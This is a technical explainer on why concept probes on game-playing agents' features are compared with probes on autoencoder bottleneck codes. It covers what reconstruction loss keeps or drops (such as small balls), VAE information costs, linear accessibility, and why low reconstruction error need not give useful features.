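# Autoencoder Bottlenecks as a Baseline for Predicting Concepts from Images of Agents and Environments

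## Autoencoders, probes and agents: the background

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrower middle layer, or bottleneck, which holds only a short numerical summary of each image. Researchers test what the summary contains by trying to predict from it things that people have names for, such as where a ball is or whether a door is in view. They often do this for comparison with the network of an agent, a program that receives images of a game or simulated world and chooses actions in it. Predicting the ball's position from activity inside the agent's network does not by itself show that the agent has learned where the ball is, because the ball is visible in the images and a network that only compresses them might give the same result. Researchers can test this by training an autoencoder on the same images.

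### A frame and its copy

One frame from a simple game shows a paddle on each side of the screen and a ball between them. In greyscale, at 84 by 84 pixels, the frame is a list x of 7,056 numbers, each from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

In this line of work, a concept is a property with a human label that someone can check for each image or moment. "The ball is in the upper half of the screen" is a concept with two values, yes and no. The ball's column is a concept with values from 1 to 84. Some concepts concern what happens later. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) is a study of an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles, and one concept in it is the direction in which the agent will next leave a given square.

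A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, often sets negative values to zero, and passes the results, called its activations, to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the network's final output is close to a chosen target. An autoencoder is two such networks joined end to end. The encoder f turns the frame x into a much shorter list of numbers, the bottleneck code z = f(x), and the decoder g turns the code back into a full-sized image, x′ = g(z). A common code size in the experiments on games is 256 numbers, about one twenty-eighth of the frame's 7,056 pixels.

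The target in training is the frame itself. The usual measure of failure is the mean squared reconstruction error,

L = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where n is the number of pixels and the sum runs over all of them. If four neighbouring pixels have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1 and the copy has 0.1, 0, 0.9 and 0.8, the squared differences are 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.04, and the error over the four is 0.015. Training lowers the average of L over many frames by changing the weights of f and g together. Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes (2020), in a survey of autoencoders, explain why the middle has to be narrow or restricted in some other way: otherwise the two halves can simply pass the input through unchanged, and the code is then no more use than the pixels. Nobody tells the network at any point that the picture contains a ball.

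Unlike a bottleneck autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder has a hidden layer wider than its input and a limit on how many hidden units may be active at once. Researchers train it on a network's activations to split them into separate, readable features. In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, DuPlessie trained one on the activations of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man. It has 2,048 hidden units for 512 input activations and never receives an image.

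### The baseline, step by step

Researchers need a second, much smaller model to predict concepts from a trained autoencoder's code. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, called such a model a probe and compared it to a thermometer because it measures a layer without changing it. The simplest kind, a linear probe, predicts the ball's column by computing one weighted sum of the code, w·z + b. Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the sum is close to the true column. For a concept with several categories, the probe computes one weighted sum per category and converts the sums into probabilities.

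*Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019), for example, compares several ways of training an encoder on 22 Atari 2600 games, including Pong and Breakout. One of them is a variational autoencoder, which adds random noise to the code.

1. They collected frames by letting a program play. In one version of the experiment it pressed buttons at random. In another a trained agent played, with a random action thrown in one time in five so that the games did not all look alike.
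2. They trained the autoencoder on frames alone, with no labels.
3. They froze the encoder, which means that its weights no longer changed. Bank and colleagues note that someone who wants the best possible classifier may go on adjusting the encoder with the labels. A baseline rules this out, because the code would then hold whatever the labels had put into it.
4. They set the decoder aside. Its only job was to give the encoder something to be trained against.
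5. They trained a linear probe from the code to each concept, on 35,000 labelled frames. A further 5,000 served to decide when to stop.
6. They tested the probe on 10,000 frames that had played no part in its training, and made sure that no frame appeared in both sets. Simple games repeat themselves, and a probe could otherwise score well by remembering.

The labels took little work to produce because the games' programmers stored the positions of the ball and paddles, and the score, in the console's 128 bytes of memory. Anand and colleagues read commented versions of the games' code to learn what each byte held, then labeled every frame automatically. A byte has 256 possible values, so each probe was a classifier with 256 categories. They left out variables that hardly changed during play, since a probe can predict a near-constant without using the encoder's representation.

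### What happens inside an agent

An agent's network takes the same kind of image as input but uses it to choose actions. *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (Justesen, Bontrager and colleagues, 2017) describes reinforcement learning, the usual way to train such a network, as a loop in which the network receives an observation, its output determines an action, and the game returns a reward and a new observation. The learning algorithm changes the network's weights to increase the total reward.

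The standard example is the network that Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They converted each screen to greyscale, then shrank and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels. They stacked the last four frames the agent had received because a single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, gives the same reason for stacking frames. The input passes through three hidden layers. In the first, 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels slide across the image and respond to local patterns. In the second, 32 filters do the same with the first layer's output. The third has 256 units, each connected to all of the second layer's outputs. The output layer gives one number for each joystick action the game allows, and games allow between 4 and 18 actions. The Atari network in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026),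 another textbook, is still similar, differing mainly in having a third layer of filters and 512 units instead of 256.

Each output number estimates the reward the agent will collect from now on if it takes the corresponding action and plays well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The agent takes the action with the largest number, except that during training it sometimes acts at random to explore. The reward is based on the change in the game's score, and Mnih and colleagues set it to +1 for any gain, −1 for any loss and 0 otherwise.

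The network learns by comparing each estimate with the next. Suppose it estimates the value of moving up in the paddle game at 0.50. The agent moves up, nobody scores, so the reward is 0, and the best action in the new position has an estimated value of 0.60. If a reward one step later counts for 0.99 as much as an immediate one, the target for the first estimate is 0 + 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.594, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between 0.50 and 0.594. Over millions of frames, points won and lost come to affect the estimates for the moves that led to them.

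This training doesn't reward the network for representing the whole image accurately. The hidden layers can drop a decorative border without lowering the score, but the score suffers if they lose track of the ball. Mnih and colleagues contrasted their network with an earlier system that first trained deep autoencoders on images and then learned to act from the resulting code. They wrote that their own network, trained from pixels to actions in one go, "may learn features that are directly relevant to discriminating action-values". The "may" is appropriate because they offered this as a reason for their design, and it needs measurement to support it.

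An agent can be trained without rewards from the game. In *Fast Concept Mapping*, Clay, König and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in a simulated three-dimensional tower of rooms and doors, replacing all of the environment's usual rewards with a curiosity reward based on the errors of a second network. This network predicts the next encoded view from the current one and an action, and infers which action came between two successive encoded views. The reward combines the errors on these two tasks, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 respectively. The agent is rewarded for going through doors, whereas staying in one room soon brings almost no reward because the second network gets good at predicting that room.

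Agent features are the activations of a hidden layer in the network that chooses the actions, and a researcher can attach a probe to them the same way as to a bottleneck code. In the paddle game, the researcher would run stacks of frames through the trained agent, record the 256 activations of the last hidden layer before the output, and fit a weighted sum of them to the ball's column, keeping the agent's weights frozen. Probes can also use other layers. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also about a Sokoban agent, reports scores for probes at each layer.

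Clay and colleagues designed their experiment to make the two kinds of features as alike as possible except in their training. The agent and the autoencoder use the same encoder design, which takes a colour image of 168 by 168 pixels (84,672 numbers), passes it through two layers of filters and two fully connected layers, and outputs 256 activations. The agent uses these activations to choose an action, while the autoencoder passes them to a decoder. The autoencoder learned from frames that a trained agent had collected. They also used labels to train a third network, with the same encoder design, to recognise objects.

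### Reading a score

In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The answer depends on the measure, the probe and its labelled data, and the network under study and its training data.

F1 is the common measure for categorical concepts. Suppose the ball is in the upper half in 20 of 100 test frames, and a probe predicts "upper" for 25 frames, 15 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its "upper" predictions that are correct, is 15/25 = 0.60. Its recall, the share of the true "upper" frames that it identifies, is 15/20 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when both precision and recall are high. For a concept with several values, researchers often compute F1 for each value and take the unweighted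 average, called the macro F1.

Chance level is the score of a guesser that ignores the features. In this example, a guesser that always answers "lower" is right 80 times out of 100, but its F1 is 0.89 for "lower" and 0 for "upper", so its macro F1 is only 0.44. A probe has to beat that before its score means anything. In the Atari experiment of Anand and colleagues, always guessing the most common value gave a mean F1 of 0.14 over the 22 games. Chance is the lowest baseline, and researchers add stricter ones, such as an untrained encoder or a probe on the raw pixels.

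For numerical concepts, the measure is R-squared, which compares the probe's squared errors with those from always predicting the average. If the ball's true columns in four frames are 10, 20, 30 and 40, the average is 25, and predicting it every time gives squared errors of 225, 25, 25 and 225, which total 500. A probe that predicts 12, 18, 33 and 37 has squared errors totaling 26, so its R-squared is 1 − 26/500, or about 0.95. Always predicting the average scores 0 by definition. Scores below zero also occur in practice. A probe that predicted the reverse order, 40, 30, 20 and 10, would score 1 − 2,000/500 = −3.

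### The question the baseline serves

If a probe can predict a concept from an agent's features, the agent may have learned the concept, or any compression of the image might reveal it. Comparing the probe's score with chance can't distinguish these explanations, because a good agent and a good compression would both easily beat chance.

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) shows why a probe's score should be compared with an autoencoder baseline. Zhang probed IRIS, a system that learns to predict how an Atari game will continue. Its autoencoder turns each frame into 16 symbols, and its transformer (the type of network behind language models) predicts the symbols to come. In Breakout, a linear probe recovered the ball's horizontal position with an R-squared of 0.85 from the transformer's best layer and 0.83 from the autoencoder's encoder, which the transformer builds on. Nearly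 all of the score for this concept was available from a network trained to copy frames, so the 0.85 does not show that the transformer acquired the concept by learning how the game works. The transformer is not an agent, but the same doubt arises for any network that receives images. The results also don't show that the transformer learned nothing, and Zhang does not claim that they do. The probes were fitted to single frames, and the transformer may add information about how the ball moves, which a label for its position at one instant does not test.

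## What the bottleneck keeps and what it drops

Zhang used a probe to find the Breakout ball in an autoencoder's code, but nothing in the training ensures that the code keeps the ball. The loss is a sum of squared pixel errors, so an object's weight in it depends on how many pixels the object covers, how strongly it contrasts with the background and how often it appears, not on how much it matters in the game.

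### The price of a ball

Consider the same 84 by 84 greyscale frame, with a white ball of 2 by 2 pixels on a black background. If the copy leaves out the ball, four pixels are wrong by 1 each, and the summed squared error is 4. Another copy might show the ball perfectly but make the other 7,052 pixels too bright by 0.03, which a viewer would hardly notice. Its error is 7,052 × 0.03², or about 6.35, so it scores worse than the copy with no ball.

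The parts of the background that never change need not take up room in the code, though, because the decoder can store them in its weights. The ball competes for room with whatever else changes between frames, such as scrolling scenery, enemies or disappearing bricks. Rare objects have a further disadvantage because training averages the loss over frames. If a ball is visible in one frame out of ten, omitting it from the copies adds only 0.4 to the average loss.

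*Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces* (2018) describes this competition in images with two balls of different sizes. As the experimenters gradually let the code hold more information, the autoencoder tended to reproduce the larger ball before the smaller one.

Factors besides size also affect what the bottleneck keeps. In *Autoencoder-augmented Neuroevolution for Visual Doom Playing* (2017), an autoencoder compressed each view from the shooting game Doom from 57,600 pixel values to 128 numbers. The reconstructions showed walls, floor and several medical kits, though blurrily. A nearby red jar, which harms the player on contact, looked rather like a medical kit, and a distant jar was missing, although medical kits at the same distance were still visible. Contrast or frequency might explain the difference, but the example images aren't enough to tell.

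Whether the bottleneck keeps an object can also depend on the rest of the scene. The game-playing system in *Drama* (2024) learns to generate future frames from compressed ones. Its smallest version often left the ball out of generated Breakout frames, while a larger version kept it in most of them. The smallest version kept the ball in Pong, and *Drama* hypothesises that this is because Pong has no coloured bricks. The component that predicts the next compressed frame could also be partly responsible for the missing ball in Breakout.

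### Why an uncertain ball fades

An object can also disappear by degrees. Suppose the code leaves some doubt about where the ball is, and the decoder paints a ball of brightness b at one guessed position. With probability p the guess is right and the error is 4(1 − b)². Otherwise, if the painted ball does not overlap the real one, the error is 4b² for the painted pixels plus 4 for the missing ball. The expected error is

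4p(1 − b)² + 4(1 − p)(b² + 1).

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = p, and the expected error is then 4(1 − p²). With an even chance of being right, a grey ball of brightness 0.5 is best, with an expected error of 3. At p = 0.1, the best brightness is 0.1 and the expected error is 3.96, barely below the 4 for painting no ball, while a fully white ball would have an expected error of 7.2.

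Under squared error, the best value for each pixel is its average over all the frames that the code leaves possible. If the ball is equally likely to be in any of ten separate positions, the best copy contains ten balls of brightness 0.1, which a viewer would see as a faint smear or not at all.

In *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) compressed game frames for a system that infers rewards from expert play. Many standard autoencoders failed to capture the position of a ball or paddle, and the object often vanished entirely from the decoded image. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) measured the effect of such losses on play by replacing a trained agent's frames with an autoencoder's copies. The agent's average score over 20 runs fell from 14 to −8 in Pong, but only from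 108 to 95 in Atlantis. Lost information may not be the whole cause, since the blurred copies also differ from the frames the agent had trained on.

### Three types of autoencoder

The plain autoencoder is the one described so far, trained on squared error alone: L_AE = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² for one frame.

*Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Bachem and Lucic, 2018) multiplies the loss by ½, and the background section divides it by the number of pixels. Neither change affects which weights minimize it.

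In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs two numbers for each unit of the code, a mean μ and a standard deviation s. Training draws the unit's value at random from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with that mean and standard deviation, and the decoder receives the noisy value. The loss, leaving out a constant, is

L_VAE = E[Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²] / (2σ²) + D_KL,

where E is the average over the noise and σ is the standard deviation that the model assumes for a pixel around the decoder's output. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the code's distribution for this frame lies from a standard one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each unit it equals ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²), and the loss adds up the units. A unit with μ = 0 and s = 1 for every frame costs nothing and carries nothing, because its value is pure noise. A unit with μ = 2 and s = 0.1 costs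 about 3.8. These costs are in nats, the counterpart of bits for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

A beta-variational autoencoder multiplies the second term by a constant β:

L_β = E[Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²] / (2σ²) + β D_KL.

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that a β above 1 forces the code's distribution closer to the standard one. This is meant to make different units describe different factors, such as an object's height on the screen and its size. A higher β also increases the penalty on all information in the code.

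When σ is fixed, β and σ play the same role. Kim and Lee (2024), in *Beta-Sigma VAE*, show that training with a given β and a pixel variance C is equivalent to training an ordinary variational autoencoder with σ² = βC. Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine (2020), in *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders*, had given σ² = β/2, which Kim and Lee identify as the special case of C = ½. A reported β is therefore little guide to how much detail a code can keep unless the paper also gives the pixel variance.

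### What it costs to name a position

Identifying one of N equally likely possibilities takes ln N nats. A 2 by 2 ball can occupy 83 × 83 = 6,889 positions in the frame, so a code that specifies the position exactly needs at least ln 6,889, or about 8.8 nats. Drawing the ball in the right place removes a squared error of 4, which lowers the reconstruction loss by 4/(2σ²) nats.

With σ = 1, encoding the ball improves the reconstruction term by only 2 nats, so a variational autoencoder achieves a lower loss by leaving it out. With σ = 0.1 the gain is 200 nats, and leaving the ball out would raise the loss substantially. The gain equals the weighted KL penalty for encoding the ball at a σ of about 0.48 or, with σ fixed at 1, at a β of about 0.23.

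At σ = 1, encoding the ball's position more roughly still takes more nats than it gains. Narrowing the position down to a block of four neighbouring ones takes 7.5 nats, while the best blurred ball reduces the squared error from 4 to 1.75, a gain of 1.1 nats.

Position itself takes few nats to encode. A white square of 20 by 20 pixels has 65 × 65 possible positions, which take 8.3 nats to tell apart, but drawing it removes a squared error of 400 and gains 200 nats even at σ = 1. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) describes an experiment in which the true properties of simple shapes passed through a noisy channel with limited capacity, and a network learned to draw the shapes from the channel's output. Below 5 nats, the channel carried only horizontal and vertical position, in equal parts, and the drawings were blurry blobs in roughly the right place. The channel began to carry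 other properties as its capacity rose.

Implementation details can greatly change how reconstruction error is weighted against divergence. Rybkin and colleagues note that common code averages the squared error over pixels and the divergence over code units, although the derivation calls for sums. With 7,056 pixels and 256 units, averaging reduces the benefit of drawing the ball from 4 nats to 4 × 256/7,056, or about 0.15 nats. A baseline trained this way may omit the ball from its code, and the researcher may wrongly blame the architecture.

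Their remedy is to set σ² to the mean squared error of the copies and update it during training. If the copies are off by about 0.03 per pixel apart from the ball, σ settles near 0.03, and drawing the ball then raises the log-likelihood by more than 1,000 nats.

Tucker and colleagues changed the decoder instead. Simple games use few colours, so the new decoder gives each pixel probabilities of belonging to a small number of classes, each with its own learned brightness. In a simplified version with two classes, black and white, the best a decoder can do without the ball's position is to give every pixel a 4 in 7,056 chance of being white, for a loss of about 34 nats per frame. Drawing the ball correctly removes almost all of that loss. On Pong frames, their decoder drew the ball much more sharply than a conventional one, with a comparable mean squared error.

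Rupprecht and colleagues weighted each pixel's error by how strongly the agent's output depended on that pixel. The Pong agent scored 4 when it played from this autoencoder's copies of the frames. When they also penalised copies that changed the agent's outputs, it scored 14, the same as with real frames. Training the autoencoder this way suited their purpose of generating frames that reveal an agent's weaknesses, but it would spoil a baseline, because what the autoencoder keeps would depend on the agent's own network.

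### Present and accessible

A concept is present in a code if some function, however complex, can compute it from the code. It is accessible if a simple probe, trained on the available labels, can predict it from the code. The pixel and nat calculations are about presence, while a linear probe measures accessibility.

Accurate reconstructions show that the code contains information about what changes between frames. The decoder's weights are the same for every frame, so any difference between two reconstructions must come from the code. If the decoder keeps drawing the ball in the right place, anyone can compute the ball's position from the code by running the decoder and finding the white pixels. That computation may take several layers and millions of multiplications, so a linear probe, which computes only w·z + b, may not be able to recover the position.

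Suppose the ball can be in one of four columns, and an encoder with two units produces these codes:

| Column | z₁ | z₂ | In the left half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | no |

Every column has its own code, so a decoder can draw the ball perfectly, but a linear probe for "the ball is in the left half" gets at most three of the four columns right. Its weighted sums are b and w₁ + w₂ + b for the two left columns, and w₂ + b and w₁ + b for the two right ones. Each pair adds up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, so the probe cannot place both left columns above a threshold and both right columns below it. A linear probe for the column number also does poorly, with an R-squared of 0.2. Adding the product z₁z₂ as an input would let a linear probe separate the halves, because 1 − z₁ − z₂ + 2z₁z₂ equals 1 for the left columns and 0 for the right ones.

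Reconstruction training does not penalise a plain autoencoder for storing a concept in a form that a weighted sum cannot read. Applying any reversible function to the codes, and its inverse before decoding, leaves the reconstructions unchanged. The noise in a variational autoencoder does favour some order, because the decoder may confuse neighbouring codes and the loss is lower if they represent similar frames. But a concept can still vary along a curve in an orderly code, and a weighted sum captures only linear relationships. Tschannen and colleagues warn more generally that a code may hold the information a task needs, but not in a form that the task's model can use.

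Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this distinction into a measurement. They fix a family V of permitted predictors and define the usable information about a concept Y in features Z as

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z).

H_V(Y) is the lowest average prediction loss that any predictor in V achieves without the features, and H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest with them. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor assigns to the true value. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference between the two quantities is Shannon's mutual information, which corresponds to presence. If V contains only linear predictors with a fixed spread, the difference is R-squared multiplied by the variance of the concept, which is what a linear probe measures.

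Their example is a set of intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computation could work out the plans from them, but a reader who can't break the cipher learns almost nothing. Decrypting the messages adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it adds a great deal of usable information. A neural network can do something similar to an image. No layer can add facts about the frame that were missing from its input, but it can put a fact into a form that a weighted sum can pick out. An agent's network may therefore make a concept more accessible than it was in the pixels, and so may an autoencoder's encoder.

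The code may hold the ball's position even when the decoder fails to draw it, so a poor reconstruction does not prove that the code lacks the concept. Manakov, Rohm and Tresp (2019) found a hint of this in *Walking the Tightrope*. Some of their autoencoders reconstructed training images well but new images badly, yet linear classifiers on the codes did about as well on new images as on training images. Manakov et al. suggest that most of the overfitting may happen in the decoder, but they leave the question open.

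### Narrower and wider codes

At a width of zero, the decoder receives no information about the frame, so its best output is the average frame, and a probe on the code can only score at chance. As the width grows, the first details the code keeps tend to be those that reduce squared error the most for the capacity they use.

*Training-Free Bottleneck Width Planning for Convolutional Autoencoders* (Guo, 2026) gives an exact rule for a simple case: linear autoencoders that cut an image into square blocks and compress each block with the same weights. The rule gives the smallest bottleneck width that keeps the discarded share of the variance within the permitted error. Guo then compared the rule's predictions with nonlinear autoencoders on 13 sets of greyscale images. With a permitted error of 1%, the prediction was exact for ten sets and off by one channel for the other three. At larger permitted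 errors, the nonlinear networks needed progressively fewer channels than predicted.

Guo's calculation uses no labels, which matters for a baseline because an autoencoder could meet a seemingly strict error target without ever reconstructing the ball. Suppose that in a visually busy game, the pixels' squared deviations from the average frame sum to 400. A permitted error of 1% is then 4, which is exactly the squared error from leaving out the ball.

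The number of units is a crude measure of a bottleneck's width. Bank and colleagues point out that even a single unit can be enough to overfit, if the encoder is powerful enough to give each training image its own number and the decoder is powerful enough to map that number back to the image. Such a code would be useless to a linear probe, since the numbers need not follow any property of the images. In a variational autoencoder, the penalty on information also limits what the code keeps. If encoding a ball adds 8.8 nats to the penalty and lowers the reconstruction loss by only 2, adding units does not make the model encode it, because the new units can stay at μ = 0 and s = 1.

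The arrangement of the units also matters. Manakov and colleagues trained 108 autoencoders on cartoon creatures, celebrity faces and everyday photographs. Each bottleneck was a stack of small grids (channels). The smallest bottlenecks held 1/64 as many numbers as the image, and the largest held as many as the image. Finer grids made the copies of new images much better, while extra channels helped only slightly, and not always. A finer grid ties each number to a smaller patch of the image, which may be why details survive better. The 256-number codes common in experiments on games are lists with no such grid.

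If the code is as wide as the input and the encoder copies the frame, the code keeps everything in the frame, and a linear probe on it matches a raw-observation probe, which is trained directly on the pixels. The raw-observation probe sometimes works well. If the screen is black except for the ball, multiplying each pixel by its column number, adding the results and dividing by 4 gives the ball's column exactly, apart from a constant. A narrower code might make that relationship nonlinear and the position harder to read. But the raw-observation probe has 7,056 weights to fit, compared with 256 for a probe on the usual code, so it needs more labels. And no weighted sum of pixels can determine whether the ball is level with a moving paddle, because that depends on both positions together.

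Wide autoencoders do not necessarily learn to copy their input. In Manakov and colleagues' experiment, autoencoders whose codes had as many numbers as the image had pixel values never reached zero error on new images, even after 1,000 passes through the training data. Linear classifiers also did better on the codes than on the raw pixels for the faces and photographs, and about equally well on average for the cartoon creatures. If the encoders had copied their input, the scores would have been equal on every set of images. The classifiers also improved when the codes had more channels, but the experiment could not show whether this was because the codes were better organised or because the classifiers had more numbers to use.

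## Why low reconstruction error does not guarantee useful features

An autoencoder can reproduce almost all the variation in its images and still lose the concept a researcher wants to predict. An example with two numbers per image shows this.

Suppose the first number, x₁, is the brightness of a changing sky and has a variance of 100. The second, x₂, is the brightness of a faint lamp and has a variance of 1. The two are independent, and both average zero. The concept is "the lamp is brighter than usual", so x₂ alone determines the label.

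A linear autoencoder with one unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and multiplies it by two decoder weights to reconstruct them. If the unit carries x₁ and the decoder outputs 0 for x₂, the average squared error is 1 out of a total variance of 101. The autoencoder then reconstructs 99% of the variance, but a probe on its code does no better than chance at predicting the label. If the unit carried x₂ instead, a probe would predict the label perfectly, but the error would be 100. Mixing x₁ and x₂ cannot reduce the error below 1, because the two decoder weights place every reconstruction on a line through the origin. If that line is at an angle θ to the x₁ axis, the error is at least 1 + 99 sin²θ, which is lowest at θ = 0. The unit must read only x₁ to reach that minimum, so training removes the lamp (x₂) from the code completely.

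The outcome depends on the scale of the inputs. Multiplying x₂ by 20 raises its variance to 400, and the autoencoder then encodes the lamp instead of the sky, although the inputs contain the same information about the label as before.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. As Tschannen and colleagues note, a linear autoencoder trained on squared error corresponds to PCA. With K bottleneck units, it keeps the space spanned by the first K directions, and its error is the sum of the remaining eigenvalues.

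Each unit of a linear autoencoder may hold a mixture of the K directions in which the pixels vary most, but a linear probe's weights can undo the mixing. Probing the units therefore tests whether the concept varies along those K directions.

### Measuring the mismatch

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, studied how often those directions are also the useful ones. They began with a linear encoder that has to serve two purposes at once, with the combined loss

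L = ‖WᵀVᵀX − Y‖² + λ‖ZᵀVᵀX − X‖².

Each column of X is an image, and the matching column of Y is its label in numerical form. The encoder V produces the codes VᵀX. The matrix W maps these codes to predicted labels, Z maps the same codes to reconstructions of the images, and λ sets the weight given to reconstruction. The solution approaches ordinary least squares, the best linear prediction of the labels, as λ approaches 0, and principal component analysis as λ grows without limit.

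The two tasks are aligned if the same encoder is best for every λ. Balestriero and LeCun use the matrix XᵀX, which records how similar each pair of images is, and YᵀY, which does the same for the labels. The tasks are aligned exactly when the first K eigenvectors of each matrix span the same space, meaning that the K main ways in which the images differ are also the K main ways in which their labels differ.

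No dataset they examined met this condition, so they also defined a graded measure,

alignment(k) = ‖YᵀY Pₖ‖² / ‖YᵀY P‖²,

where Pₖ contains the first k eigenvectors of XᵀX and P contains all of them. It gives the share of the label structure that the k strongest directions in the images capture. If the label in the lamp example is x₂ itself, the alignment is 0 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 2.

They computed the measure for seven image datasets. For images without backgrounds, alignment was high even when k was only 20% of the number of input values. Finer categories lowered alignment. For CIFAR's small photographs, it was lower when the task was to distinguish 100 classes rather than 10. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of more varied and detailed photographs, alignment rose only in proportion to k, so full alignment required a code as large as the image.

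Pong frames, like images of handwritten digits, have a blank background, which should help an autoencoder baseline. However, a digit fills much of its image, while a four-pixel ball adds little to the variance even on a black screen.

### Misaligned, ill-conditioned, ill-posed

Balestriero and LeCun give three reasons why low reconstruction error can come with poor features. The first is a misalignment between reconstruction and classification, which they tested by filtering Tiny ImageNet images before training a classifier on them. The classifier reached 45% accuracy when the images kept only the highest-variance directions, which held 90% of the pixel variance. It reached 55% when they kept only the lowest-variance directions, which held 20%.

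The two sets of directions overlap, since 90% and 20% add up to 110%. The second classifier lacked the directions that explain the first 80% of the variance but still did better, presumably because it had those that explain the last 10%. "Uninformative" is still too strong a word for the strongest directions, because the classifier that used them scored 45%, while guessing among Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes would give 0.5%. The classifiers were deep networks, so their scores reflect what information is present in the filtered images, and a linear probe might rank the two sets differently.

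"Ill-conditioned" here means that training learns the useful directions last. Early in the training of a linear autoencoder, while the weights are small, the reconstruction along each direction grows at a rate proportional to the variance in that direction. With two units, the autoencoder in the lamp example can represent both inputs, but it learns the sky about 100 times faster than the lamp. After it has learned the sky but before it learns the lamp, the error stays near 1 out of 101 and the curve looks flat. Stopping there produces a code that predicts the label at chance. In natural images, the variances fall off exponentially from one direction to the next, so the delays grow exponentially. Balestriero and LeCun observed the same order of learning in deep autoencoders, both convolutional and fully connected. They also proved that, for a sufficiently flexible encoder, the linear analysis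 is exact at the start of training, and throughout training if the decoder is linear.

The problem is "ill-posed" because very different codes can give the same reconstruction error. Pairs of autoencoders trained on ten classes of ImageNet photographs showed this. In each pair, one autoencoder was trained only to reconstruct its input, while the other was also trained to label images correctly through a classifier attached to its code. At the same reconstruction error, on both training and test images, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. The gap remained when a nonlinear probe replaced the linear one.

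The better autoencoder in each pair was trained with labels, so the experiment shows that good codes exist at a given reconstruction error, but not how often training without labels finds one. Still, a researcher can't tell from the error whether an autoencoder's code is good.

### Longer training, noise and masks

If an autoencoder learns the useful directions last, longer training should improve its features. Balestriero and LeCun point to masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. On ImageNet, their features were still improving after 1,600 passes through the data. Longer training helps plain autoencoders less reliably. In *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026) found that continued training without masks could lower the reconstruction error while the accuracy of a linear probe fell.

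The masked autoencoder is a type of denoising autoencoder, which is trained to output a clean image from a corrupted one. The kind of corruption matters. Suppose training adds random noise of variance σ² to both inputs in the lamp example. Keeping an input of variance v then reduces the error by v²/(v + σ²). With σ² = 10, the reduction is 90.9 for the sky and 0.09 for the lamp, so the autoencoder still keeps the sky. Balestriero and LeCun proved that in the linear case, adding Gaussian noise of equal strength to every pixel doesn't change the labels that the best linear predictor computes from the code, for any task. Their proof doesn't cover nonlinear autoencoders.

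Masking changes what training rewards. Medina Moreira and colleagues compared the two cases for a linear autoencoder with one unit, which reads the image along a direction r. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the pixels and ρ the share of pixels hidden, the rewards for choosing r are

without masks: rᵀΣr

with masks: ρ(1 − ρ) rᵀ(Σ − diag Σ)r.

The matrix diag Σ holds each pixel's own variance. Subtracting it leaves only the covariances between different pixels, because a hidden pixel can't help to predict itself. (The masked loss also includes a penalty for relying on noisy inputs.)

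Masking would not help in the lamp example as it stands, because neither number helps to predict the other. But if the lamp covered two pixels that always had the same value, each with a variance of 1, the reward without masks would be 100 for the sky and 2 for the lamp. With half the pixels hidden, it would be 0 for the sky and 0.25 for the lamp, so the autoencoder would now keep the lamp.

Medina Moreira and colleagues proved a general version of this result. In their model, one hidden factor affects many pixels, and each pixel has independent noise that is stronger in some pixels than in others. Masked training finds the factor if the ratio of images to pixels is high enough. Under their conditions on the noise, principal component analysis misses it however high that ratio is.

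Drawing a new mask each time the autoencoder sees an image also reduces the number of images it needs. When the factor is weak and half the pixels are hidden, the paper's formula implies that reusing one mask per image takes twice as many images. In experiments on photographs without random cropping or flipping, fresh masks gave better features than fixed ones.

The assumption of independent noise matters for games because the pixels of a real sky brighten and darken together. The visible pixels therefore predict the hidden ones, and masked training rewards encoding the sky too. If the sky in the example also covered two identical pixels, its masked reward would be 25. Small objects are harder to predict because a mask can hide them completely, and if it hides the whole ball, nothing else in a single frame predicts the ball's position.

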